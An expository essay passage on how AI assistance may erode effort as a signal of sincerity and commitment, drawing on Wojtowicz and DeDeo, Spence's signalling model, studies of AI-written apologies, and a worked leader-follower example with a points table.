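How much evidence effort still provides depends on whose costs fall. If AI makes a task as easy for people who used to find it hard as for those who always found it easy, Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect the signal to stop working. If it halves everyone's costs, some difference remains. In Spence's model of hiring, if education cost half as much, less productive applicants would also get the diploma, because reaching the level of 1.5 would cost them 0.75 points and gain them 1. The employer could still tell the groups apart by asking for a level above 2, but this works only if there is room to raise the standard,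 and apologies, for example, can't keep getting longer and more thoughtful forever.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite 2023 experiments by Glikson and Asscher, who found that people considered an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when its writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling or grammar had neither effect. These results support the idea that readers care about the thought behind an apology. They give weaker support to the broader prediction that people will also start to discount apologies written without AI, because they can't tell the two kinds apart.

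The argument has limits, several of which Wojtowicz and DeDeo acknowledge. Mental proofs matter most where people have a reason to deceive and no other way to establish trust. Friends of twenty years can rely on their shared history, and an institution vouches for a licensed surgeon's skill. Losing these proofs would most hurt people without such backing, such as a student at an unknown college whose careful email might once have persuaded a professor to help. Clear ways of distinguishing AI-assisted messages from unassisted ones could prevent much of the damage. Some of these proofs may not be worth keeping, because signalling can leave everyone worse off, as it did in one version of Spence's model. People might gain if AI ended such signalling, but Wojtowicz and DeDeo leave open which cases these are.

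### Cheap enough to send, costly enough to believe

If a leader only wants to show where the table is going, the best signal is the one that takes the least effort and that the follower will still understand. But if the follower also wants to know whether the leader is committed, a signal can take too little effort to show that.

In the route example, a follower without a signal guesses the right room half the time, and success is worth 5 points to each agent. Suppose that only half of leaders are committed and get these 5 points, while the rest get just 1 point from success. The follower can then help the leader with a second job, which is worth 1 point to either kind of leader. The follower gains 3 points from helping if the leader is committed and loses 5 if not.

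If taking the clear route lowers a leader's score by 2 points, only committed leaders take it. An uncommitted leader would gain only 1.5 points in return, half a point from the better chance of success and 1 point from the follower's help. The follower can therefore safely help anyone who takes the clear route. If the route lowers the score by only 0.4 points, every leader takes it. The follower then always finds the right room, but refuses the second job because it would lose a point on average by accepting.

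| Cost of the clear route | Committed leader's points | Uncommitted leader's points | Follower's average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 5.25 |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 5.0 |

The signal that loses the leader fewer points is better for both kinds of leader but slightly worse for the follower. If helping a committed leader were worth 4.5 points to the follower instead of 3, the follower would lose 1 point from the switch to that signal. Without a second job, everyone would prefer it. The follower's trust also gives uncommitted leaders a reason to pretend. If the follower's help were worth 2 points to them, they would gain 2.5 by taking the clear route, so a 2-point loss would no longer keep the signal honest.

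A pair can sometimes avoid this conflict by using one action to communicate and another to show commitment. The leader could say "the study" and show commitment by taking the heavier end of the table. In the *Snake* experiments, the captcha gave no information about where the partner would steer, but people still seemed to respond to the effort. A colleague could likewise use AI to make instructions clearer with almost no effort, and show commitment by staying late to help carry them out.

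The problem is harder to avoid when a leader signals less because the follower has learned the way. This saves effort, but the follower might think the leader has stopped caring, much as people stopped slowing down for the robot that had become hurried. The drumming experiment suggests that the reason matters, so a follower who realises the signal is no longer needed may not mind. Continuing to signal could be worse. McEllin and Michael speculate that a signal can seem patronising if the partner thinks it implies they are incompetent. Their participants had no reason to take offence at unneeded signals, because they believed their partner didn't know they already had the answer.
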